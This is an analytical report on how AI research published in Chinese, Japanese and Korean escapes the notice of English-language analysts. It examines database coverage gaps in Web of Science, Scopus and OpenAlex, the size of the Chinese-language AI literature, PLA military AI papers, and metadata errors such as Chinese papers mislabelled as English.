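# Blind spots in tracking AI capability and safety work outside English

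## How AI work written in other languages goes unseen

Governments, research institutes and international panels track what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, what could go wrong with them, and what researchers and officials are doing about it. They do this mostly by reading research papers, technical reports, standards, laws and tenders. Their analysts search for these mainly in English, in databases whose records are also mostly in English. Relevant work also exists in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and other languages. Some of it reaches English readers in translation or in a parallel English version, but the rest leaves a blind spot that analysts cannot easily notice.

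People disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that leading researchers everywhere write in English, so work that stays in another language is local or second-rate. Others argue that this work differs in kind because it covers military thinking, engineering practice and official policy, which risk assessments need and machine-learning conferences don't cover.

Analysts of foreign AI programmes often practise open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of publicly available material. Much of their material is grey literature, meaning reports, standards, notices and posts that organisations issue outside academic journals and conferences. War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy magazine, sorts the sources on China's military into several kinds of textbook and a remaining group of journals, newspapers, official announcements and grey literature such as social media. An academic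 database may hold the journals on that list but will hold little else from it.

### The databases

A bibliographic database is a searchable collection of records about publications. A paper's record, called its metadata, consists of its title, authors, abstract and citations, but not its full text. Eight collections matter most for tracking AI work across languages.

| Database | What it is |
|---|---|
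| Web of Science | Clarivate's selective index, mainly of journals; in-house editors decide which ones enter |
| Scopus | Elsevier's competing index, also selective but with more journals |
| OpenAlex | A free global database, launched in 2022 as successor to Microsoft Academic Graph, with wide coverage of conferences |
| arXiv | A free server for preprints, papers that authors post without waiting for peer review |
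| CNKI | China National Knowledge Infrastructure, China's largest academic database, with journals, theses, proceedings and yearbooks |
| Wanfang | Another large Chinese academic database, useful as a benchmark for what foreign databases miss |
| J-STAGE | A Japanese government agency's platform for the journals of Japan's learned societies |
| KCI | The Korea Citation Index, which covers journals published in South Korea |

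Some institutes merge several sources of publication data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) draws many of its AI publication counts from a Merged Academic Corpus of six sources, of which only CNKI is mainly Chinese. CSET warns that its counts can differ from those of analysts who leave CNKI out.

### Three cases of "not in English"

People speak of "non-English sources" as if they posed one problem. They pose at least three, and the remedies differ.

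When a paper in another language has an English abstract, an English search can find it and an English reader can learn what its authors claim, but the methods, data and caveats stay in the original language. Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria* allows a journal in any language into Web of Science if it translates every article title and abstract into English and prints names, affiliations and references in Roman script. Printing references in Roman script is a lot of work for a Chinese journal, whose authors cite mostly Chinese sources. According to *Journal Maps on the Basis of Scopus Data* (2009), Scopus also advertised that it would take journals in other languages if they could supply English abstracts.

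Preprint servers are ceasing to accept papers that have only an abstract in English. Until February 2026 arXiv took papers in any language with an English abstract; it now requires a full English version. Feder (2026) reported in *Physics Today* that arXiv made the change because moderators cannot judge a paper they cannot read and because English papers find more readers. Opponents, many of them French mathematicians, replied that the rule makes other languages second-class, while arXiv's scientific director expects it to bring in more foreign-language work because moderators can now check the translation. Non-English papers had made up only about 1% of roughly 24,000 submissions a month. SSRN, Elsevier's preprint server, went further. Since 1 December 2025 it has rejected non-English papers, even those with an English title and abstract, according to the support page *Does SSRN accept non-English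 submissions?*, which cites research-integrity problems and a rising number of submissions.

A document with no English text never matches an English search term, however relevant it is. Chinese military tenders are an example. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a large language model to pick these out of a larger set of procurement documents, had a model translate each one into English, read a large subset themselves, and checked the translations against the Chinese. The requests, which anyone who knew Chinese could have read online at the time, were strikingly explicit about sensitive capabilities, such as systems for detecting American ships.

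The requests are no longer online at their source. Foreigners also cannot open documents on servers that block them, whatever language the documents are in. For *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites in November 2025, using home internet connections in 14 locations. The share of sites that loaded was 91.3% from Shanghai, about two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and less than half from everywhere else. Deliberate blocking accounted for only about 10% of the sites. Most of the other failures were time-outs, which Brussee attributes largely to network bottlenecks. Brussee links the blocking to official worry about foreign open-source intelligence, but describes the evidence for that motive as circumstantial. Commercial platforms can also shut foreigners out, as CNKI did when it partially suspended access.

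Translation does nothing for a page that will not load, and a working connection does nothing for a reader who has no Chinese.

### From publication to use

A document must pass six stages to influence an international assessment. Someone must publish it, and foreign analysts must be able to reach it. A database must index it (hold a record of it), and a person or program must label it as relevant to AI or AI safety. Someone must read it in the original language or translate it. Finally, the people who write the assessment must use it.

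AI work can be lost from view at every stage, including publication. MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, reports that Chinese authorities are releasing less and less information, especially on contested subjects such as technology policy. CSET points out that armies and companies publish less than universities in any country. Part of the loss at publication is therefore unrelated to language.

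Labelling depends on tools, many of which work best in English. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a map of transport research drawn from OpenAlex, covers only English papers, partly because SPECTER2, the model that placed papers on the map by subject, learned mostly from English scientific text. *Beyond coauthorship* acknowledges in its limitations section that Chinese, Japanese and Korean journals are under-represented as a result. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews how well safety training carries over to languages with little training text, yet the instructions it prints for its screening model list "English" among the conditions for inclusion and "inaccessible" among the grounds for exclusion. A study of the same problem written in Swahili or Korean would therefore have failed the screening.

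Many analysts count only highly cited papers, and *Non-English language publications in Citation Indexes* (2019) found almost no non-English papers among them. A citation threshold therefore excludes nearly all non-English papers, even when the database includes them.

The arithmetic is simple. Let r₁ be the share of relevant documents that someone publishes, r₂ the share of those that foreigners can reach, r₃ the share of those that a database indexes, and so on to r₆. The share S that survives to the end is the product:

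S = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅ × r₆

The numbers in the following example are invented. They compare 1,000 documents in another language with 1,000 in English.

| Stage | Rate, other language | Documents left | Rate, English | Documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 80% | 800 | 80% | 800 |
| Reachable | 75% | 600 | 100% | 800 |
| Indexed | 50% | 300 | 90% | 720 |
| Labelled as relevant | 60% | 180 | 80% | 576 |
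| Read or translated | 20% | 36 | 50% | 288 |
| Used | 25% | 9 | 25% | 72 |

English documents are eight times as likely as other-language documents to survive every stage, although their rate at any single stage is at most two and a half times as high. Fixing one stage closes only part of the gap. If databases indexed 90% of the other-language documents instead of 50%, about 16 would survive instead of 9. If the rate at any stage is zero, no documents survive.

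With real figures, each rate must refer to the documents that passed the previous stage, so multiplying Brussee's result for government websites by a coverage rate for journals would be invalid. The stages are also correlated. A journal with good English abstracts is more likely to get into a database and to be labelled correctly once there, so multiplying separately measured averages would understate how much survives. No study appears to have followed one set of AI documents through all six stages, so the true value of S is unknown.

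The product also doesn't show which documents get through. If documents with English abstracts, foreign co-authors and university affiliations pass more easily, the ones that get through are a biased sample, and collecting more in the same way will not correct the bias. Statisticians call such gaps "missing not at random".

Analysts who read the language can go directly to the sources, which avoids the losses at indexing and labelling but means covering far fewer articles. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers connected with the Chinese military.

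### Why leading researchers write in English

The most prominent machine-learning work appears at a few international conferences, which take papers in English. Researchers in Beijing, Tokyo or Seoul who want specialists elsewhere to read their results submit papers to these conferences. They usually also post them on arXiv, which makes the work public within days and establishes who came first.

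Chinese researchers now present work at international AI conferences on a very large scale. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) cites an analysis which found that China overtook the United States in papers presented at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's main meetings, and that Tsinghua University displaced Google as the largest contributor. China sent more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), over 60% of all submissions, and the organisers accepted 541 of them, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a review of the conference by the Chinese technology news site Leiphone.

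Careers depend on such papers because Chinese universities use the China Computer Federation's conference grades in promotion and performance reviews. But the grades may matter less than people assume. The federation lowered IJCAI from A to B in the months before the 2026 meeting, and Leiphone took the flood of submissions that still came as a sign that researchers choose venues for their subject matter. The article gives no Chinese total for the previous year, so readers cannot tell from it how many authors the downgrade put off.

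Citations also give researchers a reason to publish in English. CSET found that 33% of China's papers with foreign co-authors between 2010 and 2022 were highly cited, compared with 10% of its papers without them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of language, since international teams differ from domestic ones in many other ways. But an author deciding where to publish may not care what causes the difference, and a team from several countries needs a common language.

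There is good evidence that English-only data captures the broad shape of Chinese science. Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026), in *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, excluded non-English articles from their analysis of tens of millions of papers and still found that China became the world leader in emerging research areas about a decade ago. Japan and South Korea have also long had high rates of such work per paper in the same data. People who think the language gap matters little can cite this result, but it doesn't show what the excluded articles contain. For Japan and South Korea, the argument that the gap matters little rests mostly on the shared conferences and readership, because the career rules described above are Chinese.

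China's rules for assessing research are also changing. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has ranked journals for Chinese research evaluation since 2004, and its 2025 list shifted clearly towards domestic titles, according to DORA (2026), an initiative for reforming research assessment. In March 2026 the NeurIPS organisers announced that they would not review papers from institutions under US sanctions, but they withdrew the rule four days later and apologised. According to The Wire China, the China Association for Science and Technology still refuses to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when it assesses scientists, and national bodies have asked the organisers of domestic conferences how those conferences could compete better. Moving to domestic venues removes one reason for writing in English, although some Chinese journals publish in English.

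### Work with little reason to appear in English

Authors write in English when they want foreign readers, but much AI work is meant for domestic readers, so its main version is in the national language. An engineer who describes how a power company fitted a vision model to its inspection drones writes for other engineers in the same industry. A master's student writes for examiners at home, and the thesis may contain the failed runs and settings that a conference paper leaves out. Standards bodies write for the firms that must comply, and ministries write for officials and companies under their authority.

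Military authors have even less reason to write for foreign readers. To learn what Chinese defence experts saw as their own side's difficulties with AI, a perspective often missing from outside assessments, CSET analysts read 59 Chinese-language journal articles by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. In the more recent RAND study of a hundred articles, Wang and colleagues found that PLA writers discuss scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who understand AI poorly, but pay little attention to AI systems acting outside human control, to escalation, or to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. An analyst who read only English would not have known about these omissions, which may reflect what the PLA thinks or only what it publishes. Wang and colleagues also warn that journals may not match operational practice.

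## How large the Chinese-language AI literature is

No organisation keeps a regular count of AI papers in Chinese. Any estimate has to rely on figures collected for other purposes, in different years and with different definitions of an AI paper.

### Chinese and English across the natural sciences

The broadest figures cover all the natural sciences in 2023. Chinese-language journals published about 997,300 citable articles that year, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 articles in journals of the Science Citation Index (SCI), the part of Web of Science that covers the sciences. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, quote both figures from the China Association for Science and Technology. The Chinese-language share of the sum is:

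997,300 / (997,300 + 728,700) ≈ 58%

This share is not a reliable estimate for AI. The SCI lists journals, so the 728,700 figure leaves out most conference papers and all preprints. The two figures also count different things, since the first depends on the journal's language and the second on who wrote the article.

Another difficulty is the mix of subjects, since how Chinese doctors publish is a poor guide to how Chinese computer scientists do. China's state institute for scientific information keeps a database of papers in the country's main domestic journals. *A brief report of statistics and analysis on Chinese scientific papers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found 446 computing papers from 2024 in the database with a Chinese first author and foreign co-authors. These were 1.70% of the database's computing papers for that year, which implies a total of about 26,000. The same calculation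 gives about 109,000 papers for clinical medicine and about 27,000 for electronics, communications and automatic control, where many AI papers also appear. The main domestic journals therefore probably publish thousands or tens of thousands of AI papers a year, but nobody has counted them.

The international side has since grown. Chinese authors published about 866,800 SCI papers in 2024, according to Yang and colleagues. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from different organizations that may count differently, so they can't be used to calculate a reliable growth rate.

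### Counts of AI papers

For *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2019), Ish, Lohn and Curriden of RAND collected decades of AI papers from Scopus, knowing that their English keywords would miss work in Chinese. To get an idea of how much, they compared results for a single search term in Scopus and CNKI in August 2019. Scopus returned 4,365 articles with Chinese affiliations for "machine learning", and CNKI returned 10,733 results for the Chinese equivalent.

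Ish and colleagues took this to mean that the two literatures were roughly equal in size, although the CNKI figure is about two and a half times the other. Their caution was sensible because CNKI holds theses and newspapers as well as journals, its search may not cover the same parts of a record, and a term can be more popular in one language than in the other. They also warned that the topics of Chinese research might look different if the Chinese-language papers were included.

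CSET's brief *Counting AI Research* compares publication trends in the Merged Academic Corpus with and without CNKI. The brief counts papers regardless of citations because CSET treats the number of papers as a sign of interest in a subject, not of research quality.

Later work from CSET shows the size of the Chinese part more clearly. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) used the same corpus, including CNKI, and recorded the language of each paper's title and abstract. They identified AI papers using 104 English and 35 Chinese search terms. For comparison, they also examined papers from leading AI conferences and all of arXiv.

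| Set of papers | Number | With English text | With Chinese text | With an author at a Chinese institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged corpus, all subjects, since 2010 | 72.6 million | 85% | 21% | 39% |
| AI papers in the merged corpus, by search term | 2.49 million | 96% | 26% | 44% |
| Leading AI conferences, since 2010 | 88,305 | 96% | 1% | 25% |
| arXiv, all subjects | 1.45 million | 99% | 2% | 9% |

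About 650,000 AI papers in the corpus had a title or abstract in Chinese. If nearly all of these came from Chinese institutions, they made up about three-fifths of China's AI papers. That is close to the 58% for the natural sciences, but the match may be a coincidence because many records in the corpus list no affiliation.

Only 4% of the AI papers, or about 100,000, had no English at all. Papers with text in both languages appear in both columns of the table. Since the English share (96%) and the Chinese share (26%) add up to 122%, at least 22% of the papers were bilingual. More than four-fifths of the papers with Chinese text therefore also had an English title or abstract.

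*Rapid Developments in AI Research*, a leaflet from East View, the company that distributes CNKI abroad, describes a paper of this kind. Researchers at two Chinese universities and the University of Plymouth published the paper, a survey of AI in 5G networks, in June 2021. Its abstract is in English and the rest is in Chinese.

The 4% figure is probably too low. Schoeberl and colleagues excluded every paper that had no citation link to another paper in the corpus, which likely removed obscure domestic work disproportionately. Their search also favoured bilingual records, which could match any of the 139 search terms, while records entirely in Chinese were unlikely to match the English terms.

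East View gives a much smaller total for CNKI's AI holdings in about 2021: nearly 167,000 journal articles, 27,000 theses and dissertations, just over 4,000 conference papers and 37,000 patents. These figures come from an advertising leaflet and are inconsistent, since its counts of AI articles by period add up to about 211,000. But much of the gap between 167,000 and 650,000 probably comes from how AI is defined. Schoeberl and colleagues tried four ways of identifying AI papers in the corpus. Of the 5 million papers that at least one method identified, all four identified only about 595,000.

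All these counts are now out of date, and no count from 2025 or 2026 appears to include CNKI. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) compares countries up to 2025 but uses OpenAlex, which covers only some of China's domestic journals.

CSET's national figures, which many readers see in Our World in Data's charts, cannot be used to measure how much AI research China publishes in Chinese. *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025), which CSET updated in October 2025, described the series as covering publications in English and Chinese. According to Our World in Data's April 2026 edition, the series covers only papers with an English title or abstract, and many Chinese journals are missing from the underlying sources. It is unclear whether CSET removed papers or described an existing limit more accurately.

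### What appears mainly in Chinese

The most detailed breakdown covers the army and the police. In *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*, Murdick, Chou and colleagues (2021) examined papers from 2010 to 2019 by authors in the PLA, the paramilitary People's Armed Police and the Ministry of Public Security. They found 93% of the AI papers, 51,602 in all, only in CNKI. Chinese venues accounted for 83% of papers on all subjects, so these authors published in Chinese more often when they wrote about AI. At the end of the period, their AI output was growing by about 18% a year while their total output was shrinking.

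Much of this work is applied. Murdick and colleagues sorted about 13,000 of the papers by type. More than 5,500 dealt with computer vision, such as detecting targets, recognising faces and identifying people by their walk. Only 383 dealt with language processing, though that share has probably changed since large language models arrived. Some of the work falls outside fighting and policing. About one AI paper in eight had a security-force author from a hospital or another medical organisation.

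The RAND study by Wang and colleagues is more recent and covers articles from 16 journals between January 2024 and July 2025. Some of the journals belong to military academies, such as the *Journal of Air Force Engineering University*. Others, such as *Acta Automatica Sinica*, are general research journals in which military authors often publish, so a search confined to military titles would miss part of the literature. Most of the research concerns weapons and the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and far less concerns logistics. Individual papers describe how to divide targets among a swarm of drones, recognise a radar's scanning pattern and predict when the bearings in navigation equipment will wear out.

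Even readers of Chinese could not access all of this literature. Many of the journals do not put full texts online, and for some articles Wang and colleagues had to work from an abstract or a summary.

Judging by the examples in East View's leaflet, civilian work in Chinese also appears strongly practical. The examples include warning systems for forest fires, simulators for training doctors to insert breathing tubes, and the correction of seismic data. Theses also make up a large part of the literature. On East View's figures, CNKI holds almost seven AI theses for every AI conference paper, a very different balance from the international field's. Across all subjects, the 2024 edition of a CNKI-based report on journal citations drew on 338,000 selected theses and 82,000 conference papers, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University Library's newsletter *图情新讯* (2025).

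Some of the papers matter for reasons unrelated to engineering. *Acceptance and Funding Status of Artificial Intelligence Discipline Projects* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the AI projects that China's main public funder of basic research handled in 2024. An analyst of Chinese science policy would want that article even if few people cite it.

Elite universities also publish a great deal in China. Tsinghua, now the largest contributor to NeurIPS, had more than 1,600 AI publications in CNKI in 2020, according to CSET's supplement to the study of the security forces. The supplement also covers the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven civilian universities with close ties to the defence industry. They published more AI papers in Chinese until 2018, when slightly more appeared outside CNKI than in it (3,802 against 3,781). The PLA's own universities were also publishing more in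 English than before, but most of their AI papers in 2020 were still in Chinese.

### Rules that favour domestic journals

The Chinese government has since tried to get more good papers published in Chinese journals. In February 2020 the Ministry of Science and Technology issued measures against judging researchers by how many papers they publish. For basic research, evaluators were to look at a few representative papers, at least a third of which should normally come from domestic journals.

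The rule depends on where a paper is published, not its language, so papers in China's English-language journals also satisfy it. The ministry also recognised papers presented at leading conferences as high-quality work, so AI researchers could keep submitting to the venues they already preferred.

Still, a computer scientist can now earn a high rating for a paper in Chinese. The *Journal of Computer Research and Development*, which published the article by Xie and colleagues, displays an A grade from the China Computer Federation's list of Chinese-language journals and a top-tier place in a national list for computing.

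Officials want to go further and steer the best results towards first publication in domestic journals. The China Association for Science and Technology recommends this in the latest edition of its yearly "blue book" on the country's journals, which Wen (2025) summarised for the state news agency Xinhua in *影响力稳步提升 我国科技期刊总量达5325种*. The book describes a division of labour in which Chinese-language journals serve research and industry at home while English-language ones compete internationally. The association complains that good manuscripts are still published abroad.

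So far the policy has had little visible effect on papers meant for an international readership. Li (2025) reported in *China's scientific journal capacity needs enhancement*, a China Daily article based on the same blue book, that more than 95% of the international papers Chinese scholars published in 2024 appeared in overseas journals. That percentage does not cover Chinese-language journals, where the effect might be larger. No one appears to have measured whether the rules changed the language of AI papers in particular. The Seven Sons shifted towards English before the rules existed, and CSET's figures for them end in 2020, too early to show whether they shifted back.

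### Whether the volume matters

A large literature may still contain little that a foreign analyst needs. Sceptics can cite the conference papers that Schoeberl and colleagues examined, of which a quarter had an author at a Chinese institution but only 1% had any Chinese text. The low figure is unsurprising because the conferences work in English, but it means that anyone who follows them sees the work that Chinese researchers most want the world to see.

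According to CSET's comparison of high-impact AI research, China's share of papers at 13 leading AI conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019. Over the same period, its output of the most-cited 5% of AI papers rose from half the United States' output to about the same level. By 2025, China ranked first in the world for computer science citations, according to *重磅报告发布!我国保持多个世界第一* (Liu, 2025), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

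Paper counts cannot settle which country leads in AI research. China publishes the most AI papers, but the United States leads in highly cited ones, according to *The state of global AI research*, by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, which uses a different method and sets its threshold at the top 10% of papers, finds that China passed the United States in 2016.

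The best evidence for the sceptics comes from the military papers. Murdick and colleagues used citations to group papers into clusters on similar problems. Security-force papers from CNKI appeared in 1,690 AI clusters, and in all but one of these, security-force authors had also published in English. The English papers also appeared in 742 clusters that had none of the CNKI papers. On this evidence, someone who read only English could have listed nearly all the topics on which China's security forces were publishing.

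However, a list of topics gives an analyst little information about the research. Murdick and colleagues found only 3,734 AI papers outside CNKI, spread over more than 2,400 clusters, or about one and a half papers each. Clusters with CNKI papers had almost eight CNKI papers each on average. An analyst would learn from the English papers that naval engineers work on underwater vehicles, for example, but would seldom learn how many groups do so, which methods they have tried or how the work has changed.

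Citations are also a poor measure of this literature. A database counts a citation only if it contains the citing paper, so an article that Chinese engineers cite in Chinese journals may appear to have no citations. In CSET's data, even China's most-cited AI papers received only 35% of their citations from outside the country. Wang and colleagues chose not to rank their military articles by citations, partly because the articles were too new and partly because a citation does not show whether the armed forces have used an idea.

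CSET found that much of the growth in China's highly cited AI research, relative to that of the United States, came from papers without foreign co-authors. This weakens the assumption that research by purely domestic teams is second-rate, but it doesn't prove that the Chinese-language literature is good, because many of those papers were in English.

The sceptics are largely right that a reader interested in new methods, such as the best way to train a vision model, loses little by ignoring CNKI. They are wrong when the reader wants to know who is applying the methods and to what. Analysts regarded two parts of the PLA as drivers of its AI programme: the Strategic Support Force, responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare, and the Equipment Development Department. In the supplement to its security-force study, CSET searched for AI papers that either had published from 2010 to 2020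 and found a small number in CNKI and none anywhere else. CSET notes that their staff may also have published under other affiliations or kept their research secret, so even the Chinese papers may give only a partial view.

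## How databases lose papers in other languages

A bibliographic database adds a journal article in five steps. It accepts the journal, collects the journal's records, matches each record to the right journal and article, links the authors to institutions and countries, and labels the language. Web of Science and Scopus lose most papers in other languages at the first step, when they turn journals down. OpenAlex accepts almost anything its software can find and loses papers at later steps.

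### Which journals get in

Clarivate's editors judge journals for Web of Science against 28 criteria. They check early on for English titles, English abstracts and Roman-script references, so they can reject a journal before anyone has assessed its research. A journal that meets all 24 quality criteria enters the Emerging Sources Citation Index, the less selective part of Web of Science. To enter the Science Citation Index, it must also meet four impact criteria, which favour journals that already have ties to the database. Clarivate expects most of a journal's authors and most of its editorial board to have a visible publication record in Web of Science. Engineers who publish mainly in Chinese journals have little such record, however good their work is.

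The Scopus rules have a similar effect. Elsevier's page on *content policy and selection* requires journals to have English titles and abstracts so that an international audience can read them. A board of outside experts then considers how often papers in Scopus cite the journal, how international its editors and authors are, and whether it has an English home page. A journal that engineers in one country write for each other will do badly on all of these. Scopus also excludes dissertations when it selects books, although theses are a large part of CNKI.

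In *Policy Development and the SCOPUS Citation System*, Rew (2026), who has served on the Scopus board since 2009, describes a former rule on references. Elsevier's staff checked a sample of each journal's articles and rejected the journal unless about 80% of the references were in Roman script, because the software could not process references in scripts such as Chinese, Korean or Arabic. They turned down more than 250 journals under this rule between 2010 and 2020. The board dropped the rule in 2021, once the software had improved. Scopus still requires English titles and abstracts because the board considered machine translation too immature to drop that requirement as well. Rew asks whether translation is now good enough to reconsider it.

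Some effects of the old rule probably outlast it, because citations from journals still outside Scopus do not count when the board considers other journals in the same language.

Rew also gives a rare measurement for Japan. In March 2020 Japan's Cabinet Office held about 22 million records from more than 3,600 Japanese publications, most of them in Japanese, and Scopus listed only 40%. One associate professor had about 70 publications in CiNii, a national index, and six in Scopus.

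OpenAlex appears far more inclusive than Scopus or Web of Science, but its measured coverage depends on which list of journals it is checked against. *Research on Diamond Open Access in the Long Shadow of Science Policy* (2025) reviews studies of journals that charge neither authors nor readers. Of those listed in the Directory of Open Access Journals, OpenAlex covers 87%, Scopus 28% and Web of Science 22%. But the directory is selective. A 2022 study of journals that use Open Journal Systems, a common publishing program, found only 13% of them in OpenAlex.

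### China's core journals in OpenAlex

The best test for Chinese uses *A Guide to the Core Journals of China*, a list that Peking University Library publishes and universities across the country use in evaluating research. The 2023 edition lists 1,987 academic journals, all in Chinese and from mainland China. Zhang and colleagues looked for these journals in OpenAlex in November 2024 and compared the results with Wanfang's records. One of the researchers works for Wanfang, which gave the team access to its complete database.

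OpenAlex included 734 of the 1,987 journals, or 37%. According to Wanfang, those 734 journals had published 6,453,244 articles, of which OpenAlex held 1,545,929, or 24%. For 91% of those journals, OpenAlex held fewer than half of the articles.

It is easy to misread the 24% as the share of all core-journal articles that OpenAlex contains. It applies only to the journals that OpenAlex covers at all, so the share for the full list must be lower. Zhang and colleagues do not calculate it. If the 1,253 missing journals published as many articles each as the other 734, it would be about 9%:

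0.37 × 0.24 ≈ 0.09

Coverage also varies a great deal by field.

| Field | Core journals | Found in OpenAlex | Share of journals | Share of those journals' articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and health | 253 | 162 | 64% | 19% |
| General natural sciences | 188 | 76 | 40% | 35% |
| Industrial technology | 446 | 152 | 34% | 27% |
| Economics | 156 | 47 | 30% | 21% |
| Politics and law | 66 | 10 | 15% | 18% |
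| All fields | 1,987 | 734 | 37% | 24% |

The two of these fields that matter most for tracking AI are industrial technology, where the Chinese library classification puts computing and automation, and politics and law, where articles on AI regulation are likely to appear. By the same rough calculation, OpenAlex includes about 9% of articles in industrial technology and 3% in politics and law. Someone who relies on it will therefore see little of China's domestic engineering literature and almost none of its legal and political debate.

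The 24% figure is approximate. Zhang and colleagues could match only 90% of the OpenAlex records to a Wanfang article. Some of the unmatched records are duplicates, and others belong to different journals. Counting only the matched records lowers coverage of the 734 journals to about 22%. The study also leaves out conference papers, theses and journals that are not on the core list, so it doesn't measure coverage of Chinese research as a whole.

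### Where the records came from

OpenAlex inherited most of its Chinese articles from Microsoft Academic Graph, an index that Microsoft closed in 2021. More than 94% of the Chinese articles that Zhang and colleagues found in OpenAlex carry an identifier from the old index. Coverage is highest for articles from 2000 to 2015, peaks around 2010 and is much lower for recent years. It has not grown substantially since OpenAlex took over.

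Rebuilding the supply would be hard because Chinese publishing is fragmented. Zhang and colleagues quote a count of 4,470 institutions publishing the country's 5,211 scientific journals, with 96% of the institutions publishing only one. A foreign database can negotiate with a few large Western publishers, but in China it has to depend on aggregators. About two-thirds of OpenAlex's Chinese journal data came from CNKI and similar platforms.

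That dependence made Chinese research output appear to fall when it had not. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) counted the articles, preprints and conference papers that a June 2024 copy of OpenAlex labelled as English. In this count, China's output rose steeply from 2000, matched that of the United States in 2011, and then fell to a low in 2016. Web of Science and Scopus show steady growth over the same years.

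Zheng and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that OpenAlex had credited China with papers from elsewhere and later corrected the mistake. To test this, they identified 301 Chinese institutions that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016 and checked the 50 with the most papers. All 50 really were in China, which counts against this explanation.

The other possibility was that OpenAlex had lost a source. About 4,500 journals had papers in OpenAlex for 2011 but none for 2016. They accounted for 41% of China's 2011 papers, and 92% of those papers had come from CNKI. Among journals that stayed in the database, the 50 with the sharpest falls went from 55,536 papers to 114, and 49 of them had come from CNKI. CNKI supplied 60% to 70% of China's records each year from 2003 to 2011, 35% in 2014 and under 2% in 2016. When Zheng and colleagues removed the CNKI records, the rise and fall disappeared.

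The supply therefore failed about five years before Microsoft closed its index. Zheng and colleagues suspect that CNKI had restricted access from abroad, though they could not inspect either side's systems. Even in the good years, OpenAlex captured a low and erratic share of the CNKI articles from Tsinghua and Peking universities.

The study also found that from 2016 on, OpenAlex's count of China's English-language research is almost identical to those of Web of Science and Scopus.

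Zheng and colleagues suggest that users comparing countries over time could filter out the CNKI records and rely on other established databases. This gives a consistent trend, which matters for country rankings, but removes most of the Chinese-language papers that OpenAlex had collected.

### Matching records to journals and articles

Databases distinguish journals by their ISSN (International Standard Serial Number) and articles by their DOI (digital object identifier). Both codes work less well for Chinese publications.

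When Zhang and colleagues searched by DOI, they found 192,108 articles that their search by ISSN had missed. Most of these records listed a source but no ISSN, some had an ISSN that seemed wrong, and 13% had no source. Adding them would raise the rough 9% estimate for the full list to about 10%. Anyone who looks up a journal's contents in OpenAlex will miss such articles, even though the database holds them.

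Searching by journal title often fails too, because OpenAlex records many Chinese journal names in irregular romanised spellings. OpenAlex also confuses journals. It has assigned articles from the English edition of *Acta Geologica Sinica* to the Chinese edition, a separate journal, and it has a single entry for two unrelated journals that advertise the same ISSN. Zhang and colleagues suspect that journals registered abroad are misusing the ISSNs of Chinese ones.

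DOIs could solve much of this, but only 27% of the Chinese articles in OpenAlex have one, compared with 72% of the matched articles in Wanfang's records. This is partly because of how China registers DOIs. Two agencies serve Chinese-language journals, one run by a state information institute with Wanfang and the other by CNKI. Neither offers the open bulk access to its data that Crossref provides for most international publishers. Chinese journals often assign a DOI in advance and activate it later, and some register the same article with both agencies.

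The Chinese agencies also collect less information. Their records have no fields for abstracts, keywords or references, and only 7% of the Chinese articles in OpenAlex have any references. Chinese papers cited by other Chinese papers will therefore often look uncited in OpenAlex, even when it contains both the cited and the citing papers.

### Linking authors to countries

OpenAlex assigns a paper to a country through its authors' institutions. Its software compares the address printed on the paper with a list of known organisations. If it finds no match, the paper is assigned no country, and a search for Chinese research will not return it.

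Linking papers to institutions works fairly well for papers from German institutions in leading journals. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, compared the two databases in October 2026, using 639 journals for which both had nearly the same number of papers so that differences would come from the affiliations. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between papers and institutions than Scopus but ranked the institutions in almost the same order.

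Records for Chinese journals are much less complete. Zhang and colleagues found an address in 68% of them and a linked institution in only 44%. A search of OpenAlex in late 2024 for papers from China in the 734 covered journals could have returned at most 682,000 articles, about 11% of what those journals had published.

Many OpenAlex records came from the English version of CNKI's website, and most of these list only the first author. In the largest group of articles that Zhang and colleagues matched, which they paired by title, journal and year, OpenAlex had the right number of authors for 15%. An analyst who maps research teams or looks for foreign co-authors will mistake many of these papers for the work of one person.

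### Chinese papers labelled as English

The most misleading errors are about a paper's language. Until late 2025, OpenAlex's software guessed the language from the abstract, or from the title if there was no abstract, and never used the full text. Most Chinese journals supply English titles and abstracts, and OpenAlex keeps a title in only one language. When it collected the English version, the software classified the paper as English.

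Every journal in the study by Zhang and colleagues publishes in Chinese, but OpenAlex labelled 92% of the journals' articles as English and 5% as Chinese. It labelled a few as Korean, Vietnamese or Danish. Zheng and colleagues sampled CNKI papers labelled as English from seven years between 2000 and 2016, opened the full texts and found that 99% were in Chinese. Only about 5% of the papers from China that came from other sources were in Chinese.

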